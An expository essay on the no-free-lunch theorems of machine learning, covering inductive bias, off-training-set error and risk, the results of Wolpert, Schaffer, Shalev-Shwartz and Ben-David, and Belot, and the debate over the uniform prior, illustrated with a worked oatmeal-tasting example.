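# No-Free-Lunch Arguments and the Behaviour of Deep Learning Systems on New Inputs

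## What does a learning system need in order to predict a new input?

Machine learning means building computer programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, the most common form, a program receives examples, each an input paired with its correct output, and produces a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, including those not in the examples. Spam filters work this way, and so do systems that name the object in a photograph. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. These networks often do well on new inputs, which is odd, because the examples do not logically determine the output for any other input. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s, formalise this point, and researchers still disagree about what they imply for learning in practice.

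### A bowl of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright, and whether it reeks. An *input* is one combination of the three answers, so the set X of possible inputs has 2³ = 8 members. The *label* is the verdict, tasty or not. The *target function* f is the true rule, which assigns the right label to each input. Since each input could carry either label, there are 2⁸ = 256 candidates for f.

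A *training set* S is a list of n inputs with their labels. Suppose we have tried six bowls, one of every kind except the two that are both hot and bright, and none was tasty. A *learner* is any procedure that takes a training set and returns one function from inputs to labels, its *hypothesis* h. Even a procedure that returns "always tasty" regardless of the data counts as a learner. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of functions the learner can return, which may be all 256 or only a handful.

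Four of the 256 functions agree with the six bowls.

| Kind of bowl | In the training set | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six kinds that are cold, dull or both | not tasty | not | not | not | not |
| Hot, bright, no smell | absent | not | not | tasty | tasty |
| Hot, bright, reeking | absent | not | tasty | not | tasty |

The data have eliminated 252 candidates, and yet both labels remain possible for each of the two missing bowls.

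### Two ways of counting mistakes

The easiest error to measure is the *training error*, the share of training examples that a hypothesis gets wrong. Nobody builds a learner for the sake of that number. To say how well a hypothesis does beyond the training set, one needs some account of where inputs come from, and the standard account is a probability distribution D over pairs of input and label. The *i.i.d. assumption* (for "independently and identically distributed") is that the training examples and all later examples are independent draws from the same D. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe it as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. With it in place, two definitions are available, where (X, Y) is a fresh draw from D:

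risk: R(h) = Pr[ h(X) ≠ Y ]

off-training-set error: R_off(h, S) = Pr[ h(X) ≠ Y | X does not occur in S ]

The *risk* is the chance of a mistake on the next example, whether or not its input was in the training data. The *off-training-set error* is the chance of a mistake when the input was not in the training data. In the oatmeal task, suppose all eight kinds of bowl are equally likely, the true rule is f₄ (tasty exactly when hot and bright), and the learner has returned "never tasty". Its risk is 2/8, or 0.25, but its off-training-set error is 1, because it is wrong about every kind of bowl that was not in the training data.

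David Wolpert, who proved the first of the no-free-lunch theorems, measures learners by the second quantity. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, defines it as the accuracy of the learner's estimate at inputs that do not occur in the data set. This measure is attractive because a lookup table can get the six seen bowls right without predicting anything. The case for it is less clear if labels are noisy, so that the same kind of bowl is tasty one day and not the next. D then gives each input a probability of being tasty instead of the fixed label that f gave it, and a learner still has to estimate that probability for bowls it has seen. For that reason, Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not accept that off-training-set error is plainly the better measure.

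How far apart can the two be? Write p for the probability that the next input repeats one in the training set. Risk is a weighted average of the error on seen inputs, with weight p, and the error on unseen inputs, with weight 1 − p. Subtracting gives

R_off − R = p × (error on unseen inputs − error on seen inputs),

and since two error rates can differ by at most 1, the gap between risk and off-training-set error is never more than p. This is the first lemma of Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, who prove it by a slightly different route. In the oatmeal example p is 6/8 and the gap is 0.75, the largest that the lemma allows.

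Most practical tasks have far more than eight inputs. With 40 yes-or-no features there are about a trillion, and if all are equally likely, a million training examples cover less than a millionth of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the resulting difference between the two errors completely negligible. Real inputs are not equally likely, though, and the difference depends on how often inputs repeat. Roos and colleagues used the number of repeated inputs in a training set to calculate an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, and applied this method to standard data sets. The bound was 0.04 for 4,177 abalone measurements with no repeats, 0.65 for 20,000 images of letters with 1,332 repeats, and 1.0, which rules out no value of p, for an older breast cancer data set of 699 cases with 236 repeats.

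Wolpert warns against relying on the near-equality in large domains. Many theorems about risk hold the target function fixed and average over the training sets that might have been drawn. But someone using a learner has one training set and doesn't know the target. Wolpert argues that applying the theorems to this case requires an assumption about which target functions are likely, however large the domain is.

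### What a neural network is in these terms

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers, called its *parameters* or *weights*. The smallest one for the oatmeal task has four. It takes each feature as 1 for yes or 0 for no, multiplies the three features by three weights, adds the results and a fourth number, and outputs "tasty" if the total is above zero. With weights 1, 1 and 0 and a fourth number of −1.5, the total is positive only for bowls that are both hot and bright, so the network computes f₄. If the fourth number is −2.5 instead, no total is positive, and the network computes f₁. Neither setting makes an error on the six training bowls, but the two settings disagree about both remaining bowls.

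Each setting of the weights picks out one function, and the network's hypothesis class is the set of functions that some setting computes. The four-number network can compute 104 of the 256 possible functions. Larger networks pass the outputs of many such units through further layers of units, and their hypothesis classes grow quickly. One intermediate layer of eight units is enough to compute all 256. Networks in practical use take in many more than three features. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the word or word-fragment that comes next.

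Training searches for a good setting of the network's weights, usually by *stochastic gradient descent*. This method starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small random batch of training examples, often for a very large number of steps. At each step, it calculates how a smooth measure of the error on the batch would change if each weight moved a little, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. No step uses an input from outside the training set. If training ends with no errors on the training set, it has reached one of many settings that fit the training set equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore distinguish which functions the network can represent from which of the equally good ones training actually reaches. Training may reach only part of what the network can represent.

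### Why the data cannot choose

Larger tasks also leave many functions that fit the data, just as the tiny task left four. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which the inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. The function f(x) = x fits and gives 0. The function f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, because the added product is zero at exactly the three observed points, but it gives 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and they are split evenly among the nineteen possible answers for 0.

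Most people feel that the first function is the sensible one. It is the only one of the 361 straight-line rules that fits the data. But the second function is also the only one that fits in a class of 361, the cubics with the same two leading terms. One may object to constructing the second class after looking at the data, but Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the two cases are formally symmetric without the intuitive preference for straight lines. Preferring polynomials of low degree does not work as a general rule either, because it does badly on the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

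In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called what is missing "bias". He defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples, a definition that the review *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes. The usual term now is *inductive bias*, and "bias" here does not imply unfairness or error.

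Mitchell's argument that a learner needs a bias holds for the oatmeal task. A learner with no bias starts with all 256 functions, discards those that conflict with the data, and predicts a label only where the remaining functions agree. (Mitchell calls the set of remaining functions the version space.) They agree on the six seen bowls. On the hot, bright, odourless bowl, two give "tasty" and two give "not tasty", and they divide just as evenly on the last bowl. The remaining functions must split evenly on any unseen input, because each can be paired with another that differs from it only on that input and so also fits the data. The unbiased learner can therefore return only the labels it has stored, and further data do not help it with an input until that input itself appears in the data.

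Mitchell's list of useful biases includes factual knowledge of the domain, knowledge of where the training data came from, a preference for simple and general rules, and analogy with things learned before. His argument gives no reason to prefer any one of them over the rest. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* says that biased learners can be more accurate than an unbiased one, but cautions that this does not mean more bias is better or that every bias is better than none.

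A bias can enter in two ways. A *restriction bias* excludes functions from the hypothesis class. Suppose the learner can return only rules that look at one feature at most. There are eight such rules, and after the six bowls only "never tasty" still fits, so the learner predicts that neither of the hot, bright bowls is tasty. If f₄ is the truth, both predictions are wrong. When a seventh bowl, hot, bright and odourless, proves tasty, no rule in the class fits all seven. A *preference bias* ranks the functions without excluding any. A learner that prefers rules using fewer features also returns "never tasty" after six bowls, but after the seventh it switches to f₄, which needs two features, ahead of f₃, which needs three. Evidence can overrule a preference but not a restriction, which is presumably why one set of university lecture notes on decision trees, *Chapter 3*, recommends preference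 as the better kind in general. The ranking still has to suit the task, since this learner gets the eighth bowl wrong if f₃ is the truth.

*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) calls the restrictive kind of bias "flat" because it divides realities into possible and impossible, with no degrees in between. Large neural networks also have a flat bias, since no architecture can compute every function, but their function classes are so broad that this excludes very little of practical interest. If they have a bias strong enough to explain their predictions, it must be mostly a preference for some functions within those classes over others.

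### Two meanings of "new"

So far, a new input has meant one that is not in the training set. Such an input may still come from the same source as the training data. For example, another photograph from the collection that supplied the training photographs is almost certainly new to the network, but the i.i.d. assumption covers it, and the risk R(h) describes the network's average performance on such inputs.

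An input met in use can also be new because it comes from a source D′ that differs from D, the source of the training data. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift* and call inputs from D′ *out-of-distribution*. If a kitchen never serves oatmeal that is both hot and bright, "never tasty" could have a risk of exactly zero under D. Once all six kinds of bowl have appeared, its off-training-set error is undefined, because no unseen kind can arrive. If a new cook then serves only hot, bright bowls, the old risk is still correct for D but places no limit on the error under D′.

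The change of cook is an example of what the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as covariate shift, in which the frequencies of the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. That relation can also change. If the eater comes to like cold oatmeal, for instance, even bowls in the training set may get the wrong label. The term "out-of-distribution" can refer to either kind of change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards, where the change may be in the starting conditions, what the system observes, how its surroundings respond to its actions, the rewards, or several of these.

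A large neural network can represent almost any function, and its training data don't determine the label of any unseen input, yet it predicts new inputs drawn from the same source well. This raises two questions. The first is what inductive bias explains this success, and what reason we have to think that the bias suits the world. The second is whether the explanation supports any conclusion about how a trained system will behave on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

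## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

Several different theorems go by the name "no free lunch". According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert credits the name to the computer scientist David Haussler. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) separates the theorems that put a probability distribution on the possible target functions from those that do not. With a distribution, one can prove that all learners have the same average error. Even without a distribution, one can prove that every learner fails on some target, and even that its failures far outnumber its successes. The results about averages rest on a short counting argument.

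### Counting the functions that fit

Let n now stand for the number of possible inputs, k for the number of labels, and m for the number of different inputs in the training set, with m smaller than n. There is no noise, so each input has one true label. A function from inputs to labels is then a list of n entries, each of which can be any of the k labels, so there are kⁿ functions.

The training data fill in m of the entries. Each of the other n − m can take any of k values, whatever the rest are, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For any input x′ outside the training set and any label y, requiring f(x′) = y fills in one more entry and leaves n − m − 1 open. Exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the fitting functions therefore give x′ the label y, and this number is the same for every y. Ebtekar and colleagues use this count as their basic no-free-lunch result. In the oatmeal task, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 6, so four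 functions fit the data, and they split two and two between the labels on each new input.

A count is not yet a probability. To get one, we have to say how likely each function was before the data arrived, and the no-free-lunch assumption is that all kⁿ were equally likely (a *uniform prior*). The data eliminate the functions that conflict with them and leave the others equally likely, so

Pr[ f(x′) = y | data ] = kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ / kⁿ⁻ᵐ = 1/k.

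Before the data, the probability was kⁿ⁻¹/kⁿ, which is also 1/k, so the data have not changed the probability at x′. This is because picking a function uniformly is the same as rolling a fair k-sided die once for each input and writing down the results, and knowing some of the rolls doesn't help in guessing the others.

Choosing a function at random and then testing it does not improve predictions on untested inputs. In the arithmetic example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, suppose someone picks at random a function that fits the three observed points and tests it on five more. It passes with probability 1/19⁵, or about one in 2.5 million. One could keep drawing functions until one passed, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this function is still uniformly distributed on the remaining inputs, so at each of them it is right with probability 1/19, whatever the target is. The five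 test points have in effect become training data. The same counting argument also covers attempts to learn a good bias from earlier tasks.

### Why every learner has the same average

Everything so far holds whatever a learner does with its data. In the oatmeal task, the six seen bowls look the same whether the target is f₁, f₂, f₃ or f₄, so a learner must return the same hypothesis in all four cases. That hypothesis gives one of four pairs of verdicts on the two hot, bright bowls. The table shows the off-training-set error of each pair under each target. Each pair lists the verdict on the odourless bowl first and the reeking bowl second.

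| Learner's verdicts | f₁ (not, not) | f₂ (not, tasty) | f₃ (tasty, not) | f₄ (tasty, tasty) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, not | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| not, tasty | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| tasty, not | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| tasty, tasty | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Every row has 0 once, 1/2 twice and 1 once, so the learners have the same distribution of results, as well as the same average. With two labels and u unseen inputs, the number of functions that fit the training data and on which a learner makes exactly j mistakes is "u choose j", no matter what the learner returns.

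The table covers one set of labels for the six bowls. There are 64 such sets, and four functions fit each of them. A learner may respond to each set in its own way, but its average error within each group of four is still 1/2, and so its average over all 256 functions is 1/2 too. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state the general result for k labels. With f uniform over all functions and h the hypothesis that the learner returns,

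average of R_off = (1/(n − m)) × Σ Pr[ h(x) ≠ f(x) ] = 1 − 1/k,

where the sum runs over the n − m unseen inputs. Given the training labels, h(x) is settled and f(x) is equally likely to be any label, so every term equals 1 − 1/k. For a task with ten categories the average error is 90%, which is what blind guessing achieves.

This derivation does not use the training error, so a learner that gets every training example right has the same average error outside the training set as one that gets every training example wrong. Before he published the theorems in their best-known form, Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a link between reproducing the training set and doing well outside it. He concluded that anyone who fits a function to data and relies on its predictions is making an assumption about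 the physical universe. His example was back-propagation, which is used in training neural networks to calculate how each weight affects the error.

### Wolpert's theorem and Schaffer's law

Wolpert (1996) shows in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that for any two learning algorithms, A and B, there are, loosely speaking, as many targets for which A has the lower expected error on inputs outside the training set as there are for which B does.

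A pairing argument makes this exact for a single training set. Given any target that fits the data, we can construct another by changing labels only on unseen inputs where A and B disagree. Where the target had A's label, the new one has B's, and vice versa. The new target still fits the data, and A makes as many mistakes on it as B made on the original, and vice versa. So every target on which A makes fewer mistakes is paired with one on which B makes fewer by the same margin.

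The theorem has conditions, and one short formula brings most of them out. Suppose that, given the data, the learner predicts label y for some unseen input with probability a(y), and the target has label y there with probability b(y). The chance of a correct prediction is then

a(1)b(1) + a(2)b(2) + … + a(k)b(k).

If every b(y) is 1/k, the sum is 1/k whatever the a(y) are, because the a(y) add up to 1. If "not tasty" has probability 0.9, a learner that predicts it is right nine times in ten, and one that predicts "tasty" is right once in ten. Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems* states more generally that a learner's success depends on how well its way of choosing hypotheses is "aligned" with the actual probabilities of the targets given the data.

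We can multiply a(y) by b(y) only if the learner has no access to the target except through the data. Schurz, in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, calls such prediction methods "non-clairvoyant" and notes that the theorems apply only to them. The formula also applies only to error on unseen inputs. Under risk, which also counts error on inputs seen in training, a lookup table would have an advantage over a learner that ignored its data.

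The last requirement is the equal weighting of targets. Wolpert has a second version of the theorem that weights all *priors* over targets equally, so rejecting the uniform prior isn't enough without a reason to favour some priors over others. Critics of the theorem mainly dispute whether anyone should weight targets or priors equally. The prior also doesn't have to be uniform. Lattimore and Hutter note that some non-uniform distributions leave all learners with the same loss, and the oatmeal task provides a simple example. Suppose the number of tasty kinds of bowl must be even, and the 128 functions that satisfy this are equally likely. After six bowls, each of the two missing ones is still tasty with probability 1/2, so every learner still averages 1/2, although seeing a seventh bowl would determine whether the eighth is tasty.

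Schaffer (1994) reached much the same result in another form in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*. If performance is measured relative to random guessing, positive performance in some learning situations must be offset by equal negative performance in others. Schaffer called generalization "a zero-sum enterprise". Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) quote this phrase in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, where they accept that the law is true but dispute its relevance.

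*Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio* (Harris, 2001) states a corollary of the law for a finite set of inputs with any distribution over them. The number of training examples is smaller than the number of inputs that can occur, so at least one input remains unseen. Labels may be noisy, meaning that each input has its own probability of a positive label, anywhere from 0 to 1. Under these conditions, the difference between two learners' accuracies on unseen inputs integrates to zero over all possible settings of those probabilities. Noise doesn't change this result because every setting in which a prediction is right with probability r has a counterpart in which it is right with probability 1 − r.

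Harris regrets that the corollary does not indicate where a particular learner has its advantage. He wanted to know when one rule for growing decision trees beats another, and had to work that out separately. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a companion theorem for optimisation. It states that all search procedures that never try the same point twice perform equally when averaged over all cost functions on a finite space.

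### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert's best-known illustration concerns cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learners. One sets aside part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest and counts its mistakes on the part set aside. After repeating this with other parts, one uses the candidate with the fewest mistakes. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but uses the candidate with the *most* mistakes. Both procedures turn a training set into a hypothesis, so both are learners and the theorem covers them.

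Two candidates can be compared on the six bowls, none of which is tasty. The first predicts that every unseen bowl has the more common label in its data, and the second predicts the less common label. When each bowl is held out in turn, the remaining five are not tasty, so the first candidate is right all six times and the second is wrong all six times. Cross-validation therefore chooses the first and predicts that neither hot, bright bowl is tasty, while anti-cross-validation chooses the second and predicts that both are. These predictions are the top and bottom rows of the table above. Cross-validation gets both bowls right if the target is f₁ and both wrong if it is f₄, and the reverse holds for anti-cross-validation.

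Two learners with equal averages can still differ in other ways. In a working paper from the Santa Fe Institute, Wolpert adds that cross-validation may do better by a minimax standard, which judges a learner by its worst results. The two simple candidates show how such a difference can arise. If six of the eight bowls are drawn at random and a coin settles three-to-three ties, the learner that predicts the more common label has its highest expected error, 5/7, on the 70 targets with four tasty and four untasty kinds of bowl. The learner that predicts the rarer label has an error of 1 when all eight kinds have the same label. But it has the lower expected error on 182 of the 256 targets, against 74 for the other learner, and both average exactly 1/2. This is also a reason why Wolpert's qualifier "loosely speaking" matters. The two learners' wins pair off exactly for one training set, but after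 averaging over training sets, only their average errors have to match.

### When the size of a mistake matters

All of this assumes that every wrong label is equally bad. Under this *zero-one loss*, any prediction is right for one label and wrong for the other k − 1, so no prediction is safer than another in advance. Under squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the predicted number and the true one, some predictions are safer than others. If all nineteen labels in the arithmetic example are equally likely, the average loss is 111 for predicting 0 and 30 for predicting 9, because 9 is in the middle and never more than 9 away from the true label.

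Under squared loss, a learner that always predicts 9 beats one that always predicts 0, even with a uniform prior. At the input 0, the straight line predicts 0 and the contrived cubic predicts 9, so the cubic does better there under the same prior and loss.

Wolpert's companion article, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), covers the ways learners do differ before any data arrive. The differences that come from squared loss don't show that learning from data helps, though, since always predicting 9 is a way of hedging that ignores the data. Wolpert's working paper also shows that, even with such losses, a learner ties on average with a "randomized" version of itself. Roughly, a learner can gain from the values it tends to predict, but not from using the data to decide where to predict them.

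### A bad target for every learner

The theorems about averages invite the reply that real targets do not come from a uniform distribution. The version in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, is immune to that reply because it makes no claim about how often any target occurs. It concerns tasks with two labels and measures risk instead of off-training-set error. Let m now be the number of training examples, repeats included. For any learner, and any m smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there are a distribution D and a target f such that

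- f itself has risk 0 under D, and
- with probability at least 1/7, the hypothesis that the learner returns after m i.i.d. examples has risk of at least 1/8.

The proof reuses the counting argument, with D uniform over 2m of the inputs. There are 2²ᵐ ways to label these inputs. A training set of m examples contains at most m of them, so at least half are missing. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong on half of the missing inputs, so its average risk is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This bound still holds after averaging over training sets as well, so there is at least one labelling, f, for which the average risk over training sets is at least 1/4.

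Let q be the probability that the risk is at least 1/8. The risk is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the rest, so the average risk is at most q + (1 − q)/8. Since the average risk is at least 1/4, q ≥ 1/7.

The proof uses the uniform average only to show that f exists, so nobody has to believe that the average describes the world. The conclusion is weaker as a result, because the theorem shows that each learner has at least one bad target but not whether that target is likely to come up. Some other learner handles f perfectly, if only because it returns f regardless of the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David summarize the result, in a line Belot quotes, as "every learner has tasks on which it fails while other learners succeed".

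A cruder count gives a better idea of how common the bad targets are. In *Lecture 3*, notes for a university course that uses the textbook, Bhaskara and Chang (2017) consider a deterministic learner whose training set is no larger than a sixteenth of the domain. Such a learner returns at most one hypothesis for each possible training set, and there are far fewer training sets than functions. With 160 inputs, for example, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ labelled training sets of ten different inputs, so the learner can return at most that many hypotheses. Fewer than 10³⁴ of the roughly 10⁴⁸ possible functions differ from at least one of these hypotheses on ten inputs or fewer. So for nearly every target, every hypothesis the learner could return is wrong on more than a sixteenth of the inputs.

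The textbook theorem also implies that the class of all functions on an infinite domain is not *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct"). A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if there is a learner that meets the following condition. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a number of examples m such that, for every distribution, the learner's risk after m examples exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most ε, except with probability δ. Suppose ε and δ are both 1/10. For any m, an infinite domain has more than 2m inputs, so there is a target on which the learner's risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Both figures exceed 1/10, so no m meets the condition. The argument does not apply to some smaller classes, and the positive theorems of learning theory concern those classes.

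### Learning without a deadline

PAC learning requires the number of examples to be fixed in advance. A learner might do better if it had unlimited time and only had to get things right eventually. Belot examines this possibility for learners that see an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and predict each bit before it appears.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a finite version of the task, in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether that day's oatmeal will be tasty, using only the previous days' verdicts. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. With infinite sequences, one can't simply count histories and average, so Belot compares the sets of sequences on which a learner succeeds and fails.

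His strictest standard of success is that the learner makes no mistakes after some point. By this standard, every learner succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each finite string of bits determines one infinite sequence that begins with that string and then matches all the learner's later predictions. Every sequence on which the learner succeeds arises in this way, and there are only countably many finite strings. The set of all infinite binary sequences is uncountable, so every learner fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on.

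There is no best learner, either. Given any learner and any countable list of extra sequences, Belot constructs a new learner that succeeds on every sequence the old one did and on every sequence in the list. The new learner follows the old one until it makes a mistake, then predicts from the first sequence on the list that matches the data so far, and switches back after the next mistake. (At each step it searches only as many entries of the list as there are bits so far, and uses the old learner's prediction if none matches.) It could make infinitely many mistakes only if both strategies failed infinitely often, which cannot happen on a sequence that the old learner eventually gets right or on one from the list. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had earlier used a similar argument to show that there cannot be a cleverest learning machine.

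Each learner also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which predicts 1 whenever the original predicts 0, and vice versa. If one is right from some point on, the other is wrong from that point on, so they never both succeed on the same sequence.

This standard may be too strict, since most people would say that a learner that errs ever more rarely is doing well. Belot therefore also considers learners whose share of mistakes shrinks towards zero. Many more sequences then count as successes. For instance, a learner that always predicts 1 succeeds on every sequence that has 1s everywhere except at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the bits may be anything. There are uncountably many such sequences, but the learner also fails on uncountably many, so we can no longer distinguish the two sets by counting their members.

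A game separates them, in which two players take turns adding a finite block of bits to a sequence. The first player wants the learner to succeed on the finished sequence, and the second wants it to fail. The second player can always win by adding, on each turn, at least as many bits as the sequence already has, each the opposite of what the learner predicts. After each such turn, at least half of all predictions so far are wrong, so the share of mistakes never converges to zero. Mathematicians call a set *meagre* if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it, and they treat its members as extremely rare. Evil twins and ever-better learners also exist under this standard.

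Belot's sequences include many that no computer program could produce, and learners may never face those. If we allow only computable sequences and learners, a learner's successes and failures are equally numerous, and ordinary meagreness no longer separates them. The successes are still rare, but only under a finer notion of meagreness from the computer scientist Kurt Mehlhorn, which takes computability into account. There is still no best learner, because the evil twin of a computable learner is computable, and so is the improved learner, provided that a single program can generate all the extra sequences.

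### The versions compared

The theorems differ in what they ask of the targets, and an objection to one may leave another standing.

| Version | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Counting result, as in Ebtekar and colleagues | Finitely many inputs and labels, no noise; a uniform prior for the step from counts to probabilities | Each of the k labels has probability 1/k at any unseen input |
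| Wolpert, 1996 | Off-training-set error; zero-one loss; equal weight for all targets or for all priors | Any two learners have the same average error |
| Schaffer, 1994, in the form that Harris gives | Finitely many inputs with any distribution; fewer examples than inputs that can occur; equal weight for all label probabilities | Differences in accuracy on unseen inputs cancel out |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014 | Two labels; i.i.d. examples, fewer than half the number of inputs; no weighting of targets | For every learner there is a target, perfectly learnable by another, on which its risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 |
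| Belot, no mistakes after some point | Infinite binary sequences; no weighting of targets | Successes are countable and failures uncountable; every learner has a better one and an evil twin |
| Belot, share of mistakes shrinking to zero | Infinite binary sequences; no weighting of targets | Successes are uncountable but meagre; every learner has a better one and an evil twin |

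## How can a test score mean anything if the theorem is true?

Developers usually judge a trained network by its score on examples kept out of training. If it labels 90% of 10,000 such examples correctly, they expect it to get about 90% of later ones right too. The usual justification for this inference is a theorem that assumes nothing about the target function. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule the inference out, because they imply that results on some inputs carry no information about the others. Both results are true, and the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems' uniform average explains why they are compatible.

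### A world of coin flips

With two labels, the uniform prior is equivalent to labelling each input with a separate fair coin flip, so any pattern in the labels continues only by luck. Lattimore and Hutter point out that even if people have classified the sky as blue for the last 1,000 years, a uniform assumption about its possible colours over time makes green just as likely as blue tomorrow.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the point back at least to the logician George Boole. In 1854 he considered a bag in which each ball has an equal chance of being black or white, and concluded that past draws don't affect what to expect from future ones. (He puts each ball back after drawing it. In a bag of N balls the same ball can then come out again, which raises the chance of a second white after a first to 1/2 + 1/(2N), but this small excess vanishes as the bag grows.)

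In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed a rule with the same effect. He wanted a function that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. One candidate, labelled c†, gives equal weight to every complete description of how things might be. He wrote that using c† amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future", and that this contradicts the basic principle of all inductive reasoning.

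Schurz argues that people who assign equal weights express a strong opinion rather than ignorance. In a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Schurz calls them "a priori certain that the world is irregular". Equal weights amount to treating the labels as fair coin flips. In an infinite sequence of such flips, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1. The probability is also 1 that no computer program generates the sequence, because there are only countably many programs and each generates at most one sequence, which has probability zero. So anyone who adopts this prior is sure, before seeing any data, that no computable rule lies behind the labels.

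There is also more than one way to treat the possibilities equally. In the oatmeal task, we could give equal probability to each possible number of tasty kinds of bowl, from zero to eight, and then divide each share equally among the functions with that number. After six kinds that are not tasty, the probability that the seventh is also not tasty is 7/8, compared with 1/2 under the coin-flip prior. The coin-flip prior is uniform over functions and the new one is uniform over the number of tasty kinds, but only the new one allows us to learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that one uniform distribution is, as a matter of logic, the right way to express indifference.

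In machine learning, Rao and colleagues made the criticism a year after Schaffer published his conservation law. They argue that the law is trivial and matters only in a uniformly random universe, "in which learning is impossible". If both possible labels of an unseen example get equal weight, any prediction is wrong half the time on average, so Schaffer's total is zero more or less by definition. They propose weighting each target by its probability of occurring. Performance still sums to zero if those probabilities have certain symmetries, but Rao and colleagues see no reason to believe in advance that our universe has these symmetries.

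Some defenders of the theorems point out that the prior doesn't have to be uniform, as the example with an even number of tasty kinds showed, but this doesn't help much. The theorems still fail for many priors, so the suspicion remains that they hold only for priors under which the data are useless.

### Wolpert's replies

Wolpert has never claimed that all learners do equally well in practice. In 1996 he wrote that he was concerned only with what one can formally verify about learners without assumptions about targets, and he accepted that real targets are not uniformly distributed. In his later chapter, he calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving results about other distributions.

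Wolpert's second version of the theorem weights all priors equally, and he argues from it that uniform distributions over targets are "the average case" rather than a pathological exception. A prior for the oatmeal task is a list of 256 probabilities that add up to 1. If we average all such lists with equal weight, every function gets probability 1/256, by symmetry. A learner's expected error before the data arrive is the sum of its errors on the individual targets, weighted by the prior, so its average over all priors equals its error under the average prior, which is uniform.

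Sterkenburg and Grünwald find averaging over all priors inconclusive, because one can ask why all priors should count equally, just as one can ask this about targets. A calculation supports them. Suppose 20 inputs remain unseen, so about a million functions fit the data, and someone picks a prior at random from all possible priors. About 95 times in 100, that prior gives a particular label on a particular unseen input a probability within 0.1 percentage points of 50%. Nearly all priors, counted this way, are in practice coin-flip priors, so averaging over them repeats the original assumption without supporting it.

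Wolpert's remaining reply is about the burden of proof. He wrote in 1996 that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true prior suits it. Many critics accepted this burden. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities, and left the task of identifying them to further tests of physical theories. Giraud-Carrier and Provost later proposed a "weak assumption of machine learning", that learning problems do not all come to us equally often. Wolpert can agree with both conjectures and still ask for a formal justification, since neither has one.

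Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should have asked Wolpert to justify his assumption first. The claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on a particular distribution over learning situations, and he has given no adequate reason for choosing that distribution. They also question whether such a distribution exists. If its probabilities are someone's degrees of belief, we need a reason for holding those beliefs. Wolpert seems to have physical chances in mind, which someone with enough knowledge of physics and human psychology could in principle calculate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe that the universe generates learning problems by chance in this sense, let alone with equal chances.

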